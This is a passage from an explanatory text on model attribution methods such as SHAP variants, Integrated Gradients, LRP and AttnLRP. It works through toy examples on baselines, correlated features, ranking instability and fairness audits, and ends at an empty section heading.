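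TreeSHAP's running time is proportional to *TLD*², where *T* is the number of trees, *L* the largest number of leaves in a tree and *D* the greatest depth. For 1,000 trees with 64 leaves and a depth of 6, this comes to about 2.3 million basic steps per prediction, whether the data have 30 features or 300. *Linear TreeShap* (2022) reduces *D*² to *D*. TreeSHAP's scores are exact for the value function it uses, but they can differ from Kernel SHAP's scores for the same prediction if the two methods treat unknown features differently.

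Deep SHAP computes Shapley values for the simple components of a neural network, such as a single activation function, and passes them backwards through the network with the chain rule, treating each component as if it were linear. This is fast, but the scores can depend on how the network is built as well as on what it outputs. Suppose a network computes the spam filter's bonus as 30 × max(0, *free* + *winner* − 1), where each word counts as 1 if present and 0 if absent. With an empty message as the baseline, Deep SHAP splits the bonus 15–15, which is correct. A second network could compute the bonus as 30 × max(0, 2 × *free* + *winner* − 2), which gives every message the same score as before. Deep SHAP now gives "free" 20 points of the bonus and "winner" 10, because "free" has twice the weight inside the function. Both words end up with 30 points instead of 25 and 35, and extra queries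 would not correct the error.

| Method | Models | Work per explanation | Error for a fixed value function |
|---|---|---|---|
| Exact enumeration | any | 2^*d* subsets | none |
| Permutation sampling | any | as many orders as the user chooses | halves with four times as many orders |
| Kernel SHAP | any | as many subsets as the user chooses | roughly halves with four times as many subsets; none if all are used |
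| TreeSHAP | decision trees | about *TLD*² steps | none |
| Deep SHAP | neural networks | backward passes through the network | does not shrink with more queries |

### Getting more from each query

Covert and Lee also found that Kernel SHAP converges faster when each sampled subset is paired with its complement, which contains all the other features. In the spam filter, for example, the message "free" scores 10 and its complement, "hello winner", scores 20. The surrogate's outputs for the two must add up to 60, so if it gives "free" a score of *a*, it must give "hello winner" 60 − *a*. It matches the first message when *a* is 10 and the second when *a* is 40. The best fit to this pair alone is midway between them, at 25, which is the exact Shapley value of "free".

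Fumagalli, Witter and Musco (2026), in *PolySHAP*, prove that paired sampling always gives the same scores as a more complicated surrogate with an extra term for every pair of features. It is therefore exact whenever features interact only in pairs, given enough varied subsets. Fumagalli, Butler and colleagues (2026), in *An Odd Estimator for Shapley Values*, give a more general explanation. Shapley values depend only on the differences between the model's outputs for subsets and their complements, and pairing isolates those differences. (In a filter that flags messages containing exactly one of two words, these differences are all zero, and so are both words' SHAP scores.)

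Newer estimators also fit more flexible surrogate models. Witter and colleagues fit decision trees to the sampled outputs, compute the trees' Shapley values exactly and then use the trees' remaining errors to correct the result. In their tests, the error was up to 6.5 times lower than Kernel SHAP's and up to 11 times lower than permutation sampling's, although Kernel SHAP did better with few queries. Fumagalli, Butler and colleagues propose OddSHAP, which uses only the differences between the model's outputs for each subset and its complement. They tested it on a health-survey model with 79 features, using 5,864 subsets. The mean squared error was 0.0035 for permutation sampling, 0.00024 for the tree-based method and 0.000058 for OddSHAP. Permutation sampling would need about 60 times as many queries to match OddSHAP. On a small text model and a small image model, the tree-based method was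 slightly more accurate than OddSHAP.

Another approach chooses each subset using earlier results. *ShaplEIG* (2026) uses a surrogate model with uncertainty estimates, and queries the subset expected to reduce uncertainty in the scores most. Choosing the subsets could take hours or even days of extra calculation. *ShapleyOG* (Rundel, Witter and colleagues, 2026) cuts this overhead by a factor of up to 1,634, partly by working only with differences between complementary subsets. In its experiments, this approach beat the best fixed schemes in the same total time when each query took at least a tenth of a second and a few thousand queries were enough. The extra calculation is unlikely to be worthwhile for a small tree model that runs in microseconds.

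### Disagreement between runs

Many SHAP calculations also select background rows at random, and better sampling of subsets does not reduce the variation this causes. Hwang and colleagues give an example in which a neural network confidently refuses a loan. In one run, SHAP ranked the credit amount, existing credit lines and loan duration highest. In another run, with the same model and application, it ranked savings, checking account status and credit history highest.

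They repeated such explanations on four tabular datasets, drawing 100 background rows each time. On the larger datasets, changing the rows usually altered the explanations more than retraining the model did. Those datasets had only eight and ten features, so Kernel SHAP could use every subset of features, and the differences between its explanations must have come from the background rows. The scores often changed little, but small changes were enough to reorder the top features.

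An earlier study that Hwang and colleagues cite found that explanations became more stable as the background grew from 100 rows to 1,000, though this took more computation. Replacing the background with a few cluster averages, a popular shortcut, made the runs more alike, but the scores could differ sharply from those from the full training data. Hwang and colleagues conclude that users should treat a single run as one draw from a range of possible explanations. For example, a lender that sends applicants the top three features should first check that the same three appear when it draws the background again.

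### From single predictions to the whole model

The usual global summary is the mean absolute SHAP score, the average of a feature's scores over many inputs, ignoring their signs. Software typically displays it as a bar chart with the longest bar at the top. The average combines how often a feature matters with how much. Suppose a watermark scores 50 points on one X-ray in 100 and zero on the rest, while the patient's age scores +1 or −1 on every X-ray. The mean absolute score is 0.5 for the watermark and 1 for age, so the watermark ranks lower even though it may decide the prediction whenever it appears.

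A different summary can reverse the ranking. *Statistical Inference and Learning for Shapley Additive Explanations (SHAP)* (2026) identifies the mean squared score as the other common choice, and by that measure the watermark gets 25 and age gets 1. The paper also develops a method for computing confidence intervals, which it says neither summary had. An interval shows how much the average might change with a new sample of inputs, but not whether a few inputs account for most of that average.

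For this reason *Explainable AI for Trees* (2019) also plots every input's score as a dot, with one row per feature and each dot coloured by the feature's value. The watermark would appear as a small group of dots far from the rest. The plot also shows whether high values of a feature raise or lower the output, which the mean absolute score does not show.

Mean absolute SHAP scores measure how far a feature moves the output, whether or not the prediction improves. Covert and Lee describe an alternative, SAGE, which applies Shapley's rule to the model's accuracy over a whole dataset. A feature that moves many predictions in the wrong direction could rank high by mean absolute SHAP and low by SAGE.

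### Scores for interactions

To recover the bonus that SHAP split between "free" and "winner", an assessor can compute interaction scores, which *Explainable AI for Trees* introduced for tree models. For features *i* and *j*, the calculation starts from the extra effect of having both:

$$v(S \cup \{i,j\}) - v(S \cup \{i\}) - v(S \cup \{j\}) + v(S)$$

For "free" and "winner" this is 60 − 10 − 20 + 0 = 30, whether or not "hello" is present. In general the value depends on *S*, so the method takes a weighted average over all subsets of the other features and gives half of the result to each feature. A feature's main effect, shown on the diagonal of the table below, is its SHAP score minus its interactions.

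| | "hello" | "free" | "winner" | SHAP score |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| "hello" | 0 | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| "free" | 0 | 10 | 15 | 25 |
| "winner" | 0 | 15 | 20 | 35 |

A filter with no bonus would have 25 and 35 on the diagonal and zeros elsewhere, so the table distinguishes two filters with identical SHAP scores.

The number of pairs grows quickly, from 3 among three words to 435 among 30 features. Pairwise scores can also be misleading when more than two features act together. If a filter gave 30 points only to messages containing three particular words, each pair of words would have 7.5 points in both of its cells, and each word would have a main effect of −5. A reader might conclude that each word lowers the spam score on its own, but a message with only one of them scores zero.

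## How an absent feature is represented, and what correlated features do to the scores

Shapley's rule requires the model's output when only some features are known, but most models cannot run with a feature missing. A credit model trained on income, age and debt, for example, needs all three numbers. The attribution method therefore has to substitute values for the missing features, and different ways of choosing those values can give different scores for the same prediction. When features are correlated, this choice can even determine whether a feature that the model never uses gets a score of zero.

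### Three ways to fill the gap

Let *S* be the set of known features and *S̄* the set of missing ones. The simplest value function copies the missing values from one fixed baseline, *x*′:

$$v(S) = f(x_S,\, x'_{\bar S})$$

The marginal value function, also called interventional, averages over a collection of background rows, written *X*. It keeps the input's known values and copies the missing ones from each row in turn, whether or not the row resembles the input:

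$$v(S) = \mathbb{E}\big[f(x_S,\, X_{\bar S})\big]$$

The resulting scores are the average of those we would get by using each background row as a fixed baseline.

The conditional value function averages only over data that agree with the input on the known features:

$$v(S) = \mathbb{E}\big[f(X) \mid X_S = x_S\big]$$

If the applicant's income is known to be high, for example, conditional filling draws the missing debt value from other people with high incomes, while marginal filling draws it from everyone. Sarpong and Commey point out that the two methods agree in general only when the features are independent.

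SHAP programs differ in whether they compute the conditional or the marginal average. *Problems with Shapley-value-based explanations as feature importance measures* (Kumar, Venkatasubramanian and colleagues, 2020) reports that Kernel SHAP is defined with the conditional average but uses the marginal one in practice. The original TreeSHAP approximates the conditional average, and a later version uses the marginal one.

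### Choosing a baseline

A fixed baseline lets the user choose the comparison. *The Many Shapley Values for Model Explanation* (Sundararajan and Najmi, 2019) gives the example of a rejected loan applicant who wants to know what to change. If the baseline has the same age as the applicant, age scores zero and only the features that differ get credit. But a feature that matches the baseline scores zero however heavily the model relies on it, so an assessor who used this baseline to check for age discrimination would find none.

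Averaging over many rows avoids having to pick one, but makes the comparison harder to interpret. Kumar and colleagues observe that the model may not output the average prediction for any case. If a model gives half of all applicants a score of 0 and the other half a score of 1, the explanation compares each applicant's score with 0.5, which no applicant receives.

How we draw missing values also matters. One early method, Quantitative Input Influence, draws each missing feature separately, which also breaks the correlations among the missing features. Sundararajan and Najmi show the effect with a model that multiplies two features, which are either both 0 or both 1 with equal probability. If we draw whole rows, the average prediction is 0.5, and the scores for the input (1, 1) add up to 0.5. If we draw the features separately, the average prediction is 0.25 and the scores add up to 0.75.

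### Credit for a feature the model ignores

*Feature relevance quantification in explainable AI* (Janzing, Minorics and Blöbaum, 2019) uses a model that outputs *x*₁ and ignores *x*₂. In the data, *x*₂ always equals *x*₁, and each is 1 half the time. The table shows the value functions for the input (1, 1), with the scores in the last two rows.

| Known features | Fixed baseline (0, 0) | Marginal | Conditional |
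|---|---|---|---|
| none | 0 | 0.5 | 0.5 |
| *x*₁ | 1 | 1 | 1 |
| *x*₂ | 0 | 0.5 | 1 |
| both | 1 | 1 | 1 |
| **Score for *x*₁** | 1 | 0.5 | 0.25 |
| **Score for *x*₂** | 0 | 0 | 0.25 |

The marginal and conditional columns differ only when *x*₂ alone is known. Marginal filling then draws *x*₁ from all the data and gets an average of 0.5. Conditional filling draws *x*₁ only from the data in which *x*₂ is 1, where *x*₁ is also 1. Revealing *x*₂ first raises the conditional value from 0.5 to 1, and revealing it second adds nothing, so its conditional score is the average of 0.5 and 0, which is 0.25.

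This is consistent with the theory. Shapley values give zero to any feature that never changes the value function *v*, but under conditional filling *x*₂ changes *v* even though it never changes the output of the model *f*. An assessor who wants to know which features affect *f* therefore can't rely on this guarantee.

### True to the model or true to the data

The title of *True to the Model or True to the Data?* (2020) sums up the dispute over which average to use. Janzing and colleagues argue for the marginal one on causal grounds, treating the model's inputs as causes of its output. If someone sets *x*₁ by hand, the other inputs keep their usual distribution, and the average output is exactly the marginal value function. This holds however the features affect one another in the outside world, so the assessor doesn't need to know those relationships. They conclude that Kernel SHAP's supposed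 approximation is in fact correct, and that replacing it with better conditional estimates is a mistake.

They also tested both approaches on linear models, including models fitted to smartphone sensor data, and found that marginal scores were closer to the correct ones. But they defined a feature's correct score as its coefficient times the difference between its value and its average, which is what marginal filling computes for a linear model. The test was therefore very unlikely to favour conditional filling.

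Sundararajan and Najmi raise a more practical problem. The obvious way to estimate a conditional average is to use the training rows that match the input on the known features. If the features are continuous, often no other row matches. The first feature revealed then gets all the credit, and averaging over the orders gives every feature the same score, whatever the model does. They trained a linear model on data from 442 diabetes patients, and it used only three of the ten features. The seven unused features still had nonzero conditional scores, and adding a tiny amount of noise to the data made all ten scores identical. Counting patients as matches if their values were close reduced the problem, but the scores then depended on the threshold for closeness.

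There is also a case for giving nonzero scores to features the model does not use. Kumar and colleagues cite work by Adler and colleagues, who measure a feature's influence partly by how well other features predict it. On this view, a model that never receives an applicant's race can still be influenced by race through postcodes, and an explanation should show this. Conditional scores can show it, but marginal scores cannot because they are always zero for features the model does not use.

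The two sides largely answer different questions. Marginal scores are better for finding out whether the model responds to an input, and conditional scores for finding out whether a feature carries information about the output. A reader who takes a conditional score as evidence that the model uses a feature can be wrong, as with *x*₂.

Conditional scores also depend on which features the assessor lists. For example, a model might multiply two independent features, *A* and *B*, each equal to 1 half the time and 0 otherwise. When both equal 1, each feature scores 0.375. If the assessor also lists *C*, an exact copy of *B*, the score for *A* rises to about 0.417, while *B* and *C* get about 0.167 each, although the model's predictions are unchanged. Kumar and colleagues point out that in a fairness audit, if *B* is a sensitive trait and *C* is a harmless-looking feature that matches it perfectly,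 two auditors can report different scores for the trait because only one of them listed *C*.

Frye and colleagues propose to solve this problem by averaging only over orders in which causes come before their effects. If *B* causes *C*, then *C* always comes after *B* and scores zero. The user has to supply some knowledge of what causes what, and the scores depend on how much they supply, which Kumar and colleagues consider a serious limitation.

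### Inputs that could not exist

Marginal filling has its own problem, because it can give the model impossible inputs. Kumar and colleagues describe a dataset in which the third feature is the product of the first two. If the method keeps the first two and draws the third from another row, the third will almost certainly not equal their product. The training data contained no such case, so the model's output for it may be arbitrary, but that output is still used to compute the scores.

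In the two-feature example, all four models below give 0 for (0, 0) and 1 for (1, 1), the only inputs that occur. They differ only on (0, 1) and (1, 0).

| Model | Marginal scores for *x*₁ and *x*₂ | Conditional scores for *x*₁ and *x*₂ |
|---|---|---|
| *x*₁ | 0.5 and 0 | 0.25 and 0.25 |
| *x*₂ | 0 and 0.5 | 0.25 and 0.25 |
| *x*₁ × *x*₂ | 0.25 and 0.25 | 0.25 and 0.25 |
| 11*x*₁ − 10*x*₂ | 5.5 and −5 | 0.25 and 0.25 |

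Conditional scores are the same for all of these models, because they depend only on outputs for inputs that occur. Marginal scores differ only because they also use the models' outputs for inputs that never occur. In the last row, this produces two very large scores of opposite sign for a model that behaves just like the others on all real data.

Whether that is a defect depends on where the model will be used. A watermark that appeared only on sick patients' X-rays in training may appear on healthy patients' X-rays at another hospital, so an assessor needs to know whether the model relies on the watermark or on the signs of disease. If a combination is impossible by definition, such as two features and a product that doesn't match them, the model's output for it has no practical importance.

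A dishonest developer can exploit these artificial inputs. Kumar and colleagues describe an attack by Slack and colleagues, who built models that discriminate on realistic inputs but behave differently on the kind of inputs Kernel SHAP generates, so the explanations made the models look fair. An assessor who did not build the model should therefore not rely on marginal scores alone to clear it of discrimination.

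### Why retraining can reverse a ranking

So far the model has been fixed. Correlated features cause a further problem when a developer retrains it, because the new model may divide its reliance on them differently. Caraker, Arnold and Rhoads (2026), in *The Attribution Impossibility*, prove that this limits what any global ranking of features can achieve. They consider three properties:

- Faithful: the ranking puts one feature above another whenever the model's own scores do.
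- Stable: the ranking is the same for every model that the training process might produce.
- Complete: the ranking puts one feature above the other in every pair, with no ties. (This has nothing to do with scores adding up to the prediction.)

No ranking can be faithful, stable and complete if training can produce models in which two correlated features have scores in opposite orders. Suppose income scores higher than the ratio of debt to income in one model, but lower after retraining. A complete ranking must put one of them first, say income. If the ranking is also stable, it must put income first for both models, which makes it unfaithful to the second.

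The result follows almost directly from the proof's condition, so its practical importance depends on when that condition holds. Caraker and colleagues show that it holds when the two features play interchangeable roles in the data and the training process is random, with no built-in preference for either. Each feature then ranks above the other half the time. In breast cancer data, "worst perimeter" and "worst area" have a correlation of 0.98 and similar importance, and their order differed in 48% of pairs of retrained models. Correlation alone is not enough to make the order unstable. In a set of loan data, age and length of credit history have a correlation of 0.86, but age was about three times as important and the ranking was stable.

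The mechanism is easiest to see in gradient boosting, which builds decision trees one after another, each trained on the errors that the earlier ones left. Suppose two features have correlation ρ. The one that the first tree happens to choose absorbs the signal they share, and only a fraction 1 − ρ² of the other's variance remains for later trees to use. In a simplified model of this process, Caraker and colleagues derive the ratio between the two features' scores:

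$$\frac{\phi_{\text{first}}}{\phi_{\text{other}}} = \frac{1}{1-\rho^2}$$

The ratio is 1.33 at a correlation of 0.5 and 5.26 at 0.9. A new random seed can reverse the ranking of the two features.

The formula greatly overstates the effect in real models. Caraker and colleagues measured how often trees of various depths used each feature at a correlation of 0.9, and found ratios between 1.3 and 2.5. They describe the formula as an order-of-magnitude prediction. In their analysis, the ratio is infinite for lasso, which keeps one feature of a correlated group and drops the rest. For a random forest, the ratio approaches 1 as the number of trees grows, because the trees are trained independently.

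### How often rankings change

Caraker and colleagues trained 20 gradient-boosted models on each of 77 public datasets, changing only the seed. They called a dataset unstable if, for at least one correlated pair of features, more than 10% of the models disagreed with the majority about which feature ranked higher. Fifty-two datasets (68%) were unstable. The share was 35% among datasets with fewer than 20 features and 93% among the rest.

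A dataset counts toward the 68% if it has even one unstable pair, so the figure does not mean that most rankings are unreliable. Caraker and colleagues consider the figure conservative because 20 models would reveal a pair with a true disagreement rate of 10% only about a third of the time. But they also calculate that a pair with a true rate of 5% would be wrongly flagged 7.5% of the time, and a dataset with hundreds of correlated pairs has many chances for such an error.

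Changes in the training data can also make the ranking unstable. When Caraker and colleagues switched off the random sampling of rows and columns during training, all 50 of their gradient-boosted models gave the same ranking. When they trained each model on a different 80% of the data, the rankings varied again. A developer who fixes the seed can thus reproduce a ranking exactly, but it may change when the data is next updated.

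Neural networks were less stable, with 87% of feature pairs unstable across 20 networks trained on the breast cancer data. To check whether Kernel SHAP's randomness was responsible, Caraker and colleagues explained one network 20 times with different background rows, and only 11% of pairs were unstable. Hwang and colleagues usually found that the background rows mattered more on their larger datasets, but they looked at single predictions. Caraker's rankings average over many predictions, which probably cancels much of the noise from the background rows.

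### Averaging over retrained models

The proposed remedy, which Caraker and colleagues call DASH, drops the requirement to rank every pair of features. The developer trains several models with different seeds, averages their global SHAP scores, and reports features as tied if the gap between their scores is too small to distinguish from noise. On artificial data with a correlation of 0.9, averaging 25 models reduced the rate at which correlated pairs changed order from 18.7% to 3.7%.

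Closely matched features need far more models. For "worst perimeter" and "worst area", the rate was 45% with one model and still 30% with averages of 25. Caraker and colleagues estimate the number of models needed to bring the rate down to 5% as

$$M \approx 2.71\,\frac{\sigma^2}{\Delta^2}$$

where Δ is the average gap between the two features' scores and σ is the standard deviation of that gap across models. For this pair the answer is about 120. Reporting a tie is cheaper and loses little, since the two measurements are nearly interchangeable.

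Switching to conditional scores does not always solve the problem. A feature and its exact copy get equal conditional scores in every model, as in the two-feature example. Caraker and colleagues prove that the impossibility still applies to two features that are correlated but not identical, if they have equal effects and symmetric causal roles. Their experiments on this point used the SHAP software's interventional mode, so they provide little evidence about conditional scores.

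Scores averaged across retrained models describe what the training process tends to produce, and the model under review may differ. An assessor reviewing a network that a hospital is about to deploy needs to know what that network relies on, even if a retrained one would rely on something else. Caraker and colleagues recommend single-model scores, with a warning about instability, for debugging a deployed model. Averaging is also impossible for an outside assessor who has only the finished model, and impractical for anyone whose model is too expensive to train 25 times.

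### Checking for a proxy

A proxy is a feature that stands in for a protected trait, as a postcode can for race. Suppose *x*₁ in the two-feature example is the postcode and *x*₂ is race. The marginal score for race is zero, which could lead an assessor to clear the model even though its output matches race perfectly. The conditional score is 0.25, which could lead another assessor to report that the model takes race as an input, although it does not. Sundararajan and Najmi warn of the second mistake. The original TreeSHAP approximates the conditional average, but it would also miss the link to race because it gives a score of zero to any feature absent from the trees.

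Retraining makes rankings of proxies even less reliable. Caraker and colleagues show that if a proxy and a legitimate feature are correlated and about equally important, which one ranks higher in a single model is close to a coin flip. They conclude that audits for proxy discrimination based on one model's SHAP scores are unreliable. That is true if the audit is meant to judge the training process, or if it relies on which feature ranks higher. But the audit may still be right about the model it examined, and a proxy ranked second can affect that model's decisions.

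Caraker and colleagues simulated 10,000 loan applications with five correlated kinds of income, such as salary and bonus, and trained 25 models. For 43% of the rejected applicants, the main reason given for rejection depended on which model was used.

An assessor can avoid some of these problems by scoring correlated features as a group. In the two-feature example, the group's score is 0.5 for all four models with either marginal or conditional filling, because the method never combines one person's *x*₁ with another's *x*₂. A group score cannot show which feature in the group the model uses, so a check for proxies also needs direct tests. Comparing the model's outputs across racial groups shows whether they differ by race, and changing only the postcode in realistic applications shows whether the model responds to it.

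## Gradient-based attribution in deep networks

LIME and SHAP analyze a model only by querying it, often thousands of times. An assessor who has a neural network's weights can also examine how the network computes its output. After a forward pass from input to output, the software used to train networks can compute the slope of the output with respect to every input in a single backward pass. Gradient-based methods turn these slopes into attribution scores.

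### The gradient and saturation

The gradient contains one slope for each feature, ∂*f*/∂*x*ᵢ, the rate at which the output changes when that feature changes slightly and the rest stay fixed. A common variant, gradient times input, multiplies each slope by the feature's value. In a linear model this gives the coefficient times the value, which practitioners already inspect when they debug predictions. *Learning Important Features Through Propagating Activation Differences* (Shrikumar, Greenside and Kundaje, 2017) points out that gradient times input implicitly uses a baseline of zero. It estimates how much the output would change if the feature went to zero and the slope stayed constant.

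The slope often does not stay the same. Sundararajan, Taly and Yan (2017), in *Axiomatic Attribution for Deep Networks*, use a network with one input:

$$f(x) = 1 - \max(0,\, 1 - x)$$

If a network's output rises from 0 to 1 as *x* goes from 0 to 1 and then stays at 1, the slope at *x* = 2 is 0. The gradient and gradient times input therefore both give *x* a score of 0 there, although moving *x* from 0 to 2 raised the output by 1. This problem is called saturation. LIME can have it too, if all its altered copies of the input lie on the flat part of the function.

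Deleting features one at a time does not always reveal which ones matter. Shrikumar and colleagues describe a network that adds two inputs and caps the result at 1. If both inputs are 1, resetting either to 0 leaves the output at 1, so each appears irrelevant. An X-ray model that is certain of a diagnosis from either of two signs would behave the same way when both are present.

Gradients can also change abruptly when the output barely changes. For example, the function max(0, *x* − 10) has the form of a typical unit in a neural network. As *x* rises from 9.99 to 10.01, the gradient-times-input score jumps from 0 to 10.01, while the output rises only from 0 to 0.01. A deep network combines many such units, so its gradients can vary erratically between nearly identical inputs, and the resulting maps of pixel scores look noisy.

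### Averaging out the noise

SmoothGrad, introduced in 2017, adds random noise to the input *N* times and averages the gradients:

$$\phi_i = \frac{1}{N}\sum_{k=1}^{N} \frac{\partial f(x + \varepsilon_k)}{\partial x_i}$$

The user chooses how many noisy copies of the input to average over and how much noise to add. *Playing the network backward* (2026) tests SmoothGrad on images with 50 copies and noise of 15% of the input range. The highest-scoring pixel fell on the labelled object in 79% of cases, compared with 56% for the plain gradient. Small changes to the image also altered SmoothGrad's scores about half as much as the plain gradient's.

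A map that highlights the object looks plausible, but the network may be using the background. Some gradient-based methods also fail randomisation tests, which scramble the network's weights and check whether the scores change. SmoothGrad does little about saturation. In the one-input example, with noise of 0.3, only about 4 noisy copies in 10,000 would land below *x* = 1, where the slope is 1, so the average slope would still be almost exactly 0.

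### Integrated Gradients

Sundararajan and colleagues solve the saturation problem by adding up the slopes along the whole way from a baseline *x*′ to the input:

$$\phi_i = (x_i - x'_i)\int_0^1 \frac{\partial f\big(x' + \alpha(x - x')\big)}{\partial x_i}\, d\alpha$$

As α goes from 0 to 1, the point moves in a straight line from the baseline to the input. In the saturation example, the baseline is 0 and the input is 2, so the point is at 2α. The slope is 1 for the first half of the path and 0 for the second, so the integral is ½ and the score is 2 × ½ = 1, which equals the whole change in the output.

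Software approximates the integral with a sum over equally spaced points. Three points, at ⅔, 1⅓ and 2, would give a score of 0.67 instead of 1. Sundararajan and colleagues found that 20 to 300 points usually brought the total within 5% of the correct value, though a translation system needed 100 to 1,000. Because of completeness, a user can check the approximation by comparing the sum of the scores with the change in the prediction, and add points if they differ.

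The method exposed faults in two of the researchers' networks. One network, which sorted questions by the type of answer they required, treated the name "charles" as evidence for a yes-or-no question. In a chemistry network, the method gave identical scores to atoms in the same molecule that had different neighbours. The researchers traced this to a flaw in the network's design that prevented it from distinguishing those atoms.

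### Axioms, baselines and paths

Integrated Gradients has several properties besides completeness:

- Sensitivity: if the input and the baseline differ in one feature and the outputs differ, that feature has a nonzero score. The plain gradient fails this in the saturation example.
- Implementation invariance: two networks with the same output for every possible input have the same scores.
- Dummy: a feature that never affects the output scores zero.
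- Linearity: if a model is a weighted sum of two others, its scores are the same weighted sum of theirs.

Other paths from the baseline to the input also satisfy these conditions. Sundararajan and colleagues argue for the straight line because it is the only single path that always gives equal scores to features with equal values and interchangeable roles. Later researchers found counterexamples to the original uniqueness claims. In *Four Axiomatic Characterizations of the Integrated Gradients Attribution Method*, Lundstrom and Razaviyayn (2023) give four corrected sets of axioms, each of which only integrated gradients satisfies within a class of attribution methods.

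A method can be the only one that satisfies a set of axioms and still give odd results. Suppose a model outputs the smaller of two numbers, the baseline is (0, 0) and the input is (1, 3). The first number is the smaller one along the straight line from baseline to input, so Integrated Gradients gives it the full score of 1 and gives the second number 0, even though resetting the second number to 0 would also reduce the output to 0. Shapley values, which average over paths that change one feature at a time, give each number ½. Sundararajan and colleagues call the choice between these answers somewhat subjective.

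Implementation invariance applies only to networks that agree on every input, including inputs no user could send. The two networks used earlier for the spam filter's 30-point bonus give every real message the same score, but Deep SHAP scored them differently. Integrated Gradients does too, splitting the bonus 15–15 for the first network and 20–10 for the second, because its path includes inputs where words are only partly present, and the networks differ on those. If "free" and "winner" are each three-quarters present, the first network gives a bonus of 15 and the second 7.5.

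The baseline matters just as much. In the saturation example, changing the baseline from 0 to 1 gives a score of 0, because the output is the same at 1 and 2. For photographs, the usual baseline is a black image, so a black pixel always scores zero, even if the network relies on a dark patch to recognise a tumour.

Sundararajan and colleagues recommend a baseline with an output near zero and no visible content. An output near zero is not enough, because someone could imperceptibly alter a picture of a microscope until its score for "elephant" was zero. If that picture were the baseline, the attributions would partly reflect the microscope. For text they use a vector of zeros, which corresponds to no word. Expected Gradients, mentioned in *Interpreting Deep Neural Networks with the Package innsight* (2023), averages over many baselines instead of relying on one.

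### Passing credit back through the layers

Layer-wise relevance propagation (LRP), which dates from 2015, starts with the output and divides it among the neurons that produced it. Each neuron then divides its share among its own inputs, and so on until the shares reach the features. The total should stay the same at every layer, a property called conservation. For a layer that computes weighted sums, the basic rule is

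$$R_i = \sum_j \frac{x_i w_{ij}}{z_j + \varepsilon}\, R_j$$

where *R*ⱼ is the share that neuron *j* received, *x*ᵢ*w*ᵢⱼ is the contribution of input *i* to that neuron, and *z*ⱼ is the neuron's total. The small number ε prevents division by zero. If a neuron has received 8 points and its two inputs contributed 3 and 1 to its total, they get about 6 and 2. Sarpong and Commey note that in networks of standard units without constant terms, this rule gives the same scores as gradient times input. LRP's advantages therefore come mostly from special rules for particular kinds of layer.

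DeepLIFT, the method of Shrikumar and colleagues, runs the network on both the input and a baseline, records how much each neuron changed, and passes these differences back through the network. For a function with one input, it replaces the slope with a multiplier, which is the change in output divided by the change in input. In the saturation example, 1 − *x* falls by 2, from 1 to −1, but max(0, 1 − *x*) falls by only 1, so the multiplier is ½. The two subtractions each have a multiplier of −1, whose product is 1. Multiplying ½ by the change in *x*, which is 2, gives the correct score of 1 in one backward pass.

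The drawback of this saving is that scores can depend on how a programmer divides the function into intermediate steps. Gradients avoid this because they obey the chain rule, which ratios of larger changes do not obey in general. Sundararajan and colleagues give an example of two networks that produce identical outputs for every input but receive different scores from DeepLIFT and LRP.

### Grad-CAM for images

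Grad-CAM produces a rough map of the regions that support one class. It applies to convolutional networks, which scan an image for patterns and record in a grid, called a feature map, where each pattern appears. The method averages the gradient of the class score over each map *A*ₖ to get a weight *a*ₖ, and then combines the maps:

$$\text{Grad-CAM} = \max\Big(0,\ \sum_k a_k A_k\Big)$$

Users normally take the maps from the last convolutional layer. *Towards Better Explanations of Class Activation Mapping* (2021) gives the usual reason, that this layer offers the best compromise between meaningful patterns and precise locations. These maps are still coarse. In ResNet-50, a widely used network, they have 7 × 7 cells for an image 224 pixels wide, so a small watermark may share a cell with part of a lung. The formula also discards negative values, so the resulting map does not show evidence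 against the class.

A sharper version, Guided Grad-CAM, multiplies this map by pixel scores from Guided Backpropagation. Shrikumar and colleagues warn that Guided Backpropagation discards negative signals during the backward pass, so it can miss features that lowered the output.

### Rules for transformers

Most current language models are transformers, which create difficulties for the older rules. In the attention layers, each token collects information from other tokens, weighted by how well they match. The network computes the weights with the softmax function, which makes them add up to 1, and then multiplies them by the information. Early adaptations of LRP left out parts of the computation. According to *A Close Look at Decomposition-based XAI-Methods for Transformer Language Models* (2025), one early implementation did not redistribute relevance through the layers between the attention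 layers.

*AttnLRP* (Achtibat, Hatefi and colleagues, 2024) derives a rule for each difficult step. When two computed quantities are multiplied, each gets half the credit. For softmax, the method uses a linear approximation and lets a constant term absorb some of the credit, because softmax gives equal, nonzero weights even when all its inputs are zero. Credit passes back unchanged through normalisation layers, which rescale their inputs, because a linear approximation there would lose almost all of it to the constant term.

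Achtibat and colleagues tested the scores by removing features in order of relevance, once starting with the most relevant and once with the least relevant. If the scores are faithful, the output should fall quickly in the first case and slowly in the second. The table shows the area between the two curves. A larger area is better, and random scores give an area of about 0.

| Method | Vision transformer, photographs | LLaMA 2-7B, film reviews | LLaMA 2-7B, next word |
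|---|---|---|---|
| Gradient times input | 0.80 | 0.12 | 0.18 |
| SmoothGrad | −0.04 | 0.25 | −2.22 |
| Integrated Gradients | 1.54 | 1.23 | 4.05 |
| Kernel SHAP | 4.71 | not run | not run |
| CP-LRP | 2.53 | 1.72 | 7.85 |
| AttnLRP | 6.19 | 2.50 | 10.93 |

SmoothGrad did no better than chance on photographs and worse than chance on next-word prediction, though it did well on the other image benchmark. CP-LRP is an earlier version of LRP that treats the attention weights as fixed numbers. AttnLRP's lead over CP-LRP on photographs came almost entirely from a noise-reducing rule for the ordinary layers, since CP-LRP reached 6.06 with the same rule. Neither method used that rule on the language model, so AttnLRP's lead there must have come from how it handles the steps specific to transformers.

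A different test reverses the ranking of the two methods. *When LRP Diverges from Leave-One-Out in Transformers* (You, Zeng and colleagues, 2025) compares both methods' attributions with the effect of removing one token at a time from the inputs of BERT, a smaller language model. CP-LRP agreed better with those effects, and ignoring the softmax step helped most in the middle and late layers. Removing single tokens is an imperfect standard because of saturation, so this result does not settle which method is more faithful.

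Work by You and colleagues also shows that AttnLRP's scores depend on how the network is written. Take the product 2 × 3 × 4 = 24. If the network computes (2 × 3) × 4, the three numbers get scores of 6, 6 and 12 under the halving rule. If it computes 2 × (3 × 4), they get 12, 6 and 6. Integrated Gradients with a baseline of zero gives each number a score of 8 in both cases.

### Results from 2025 and 2026

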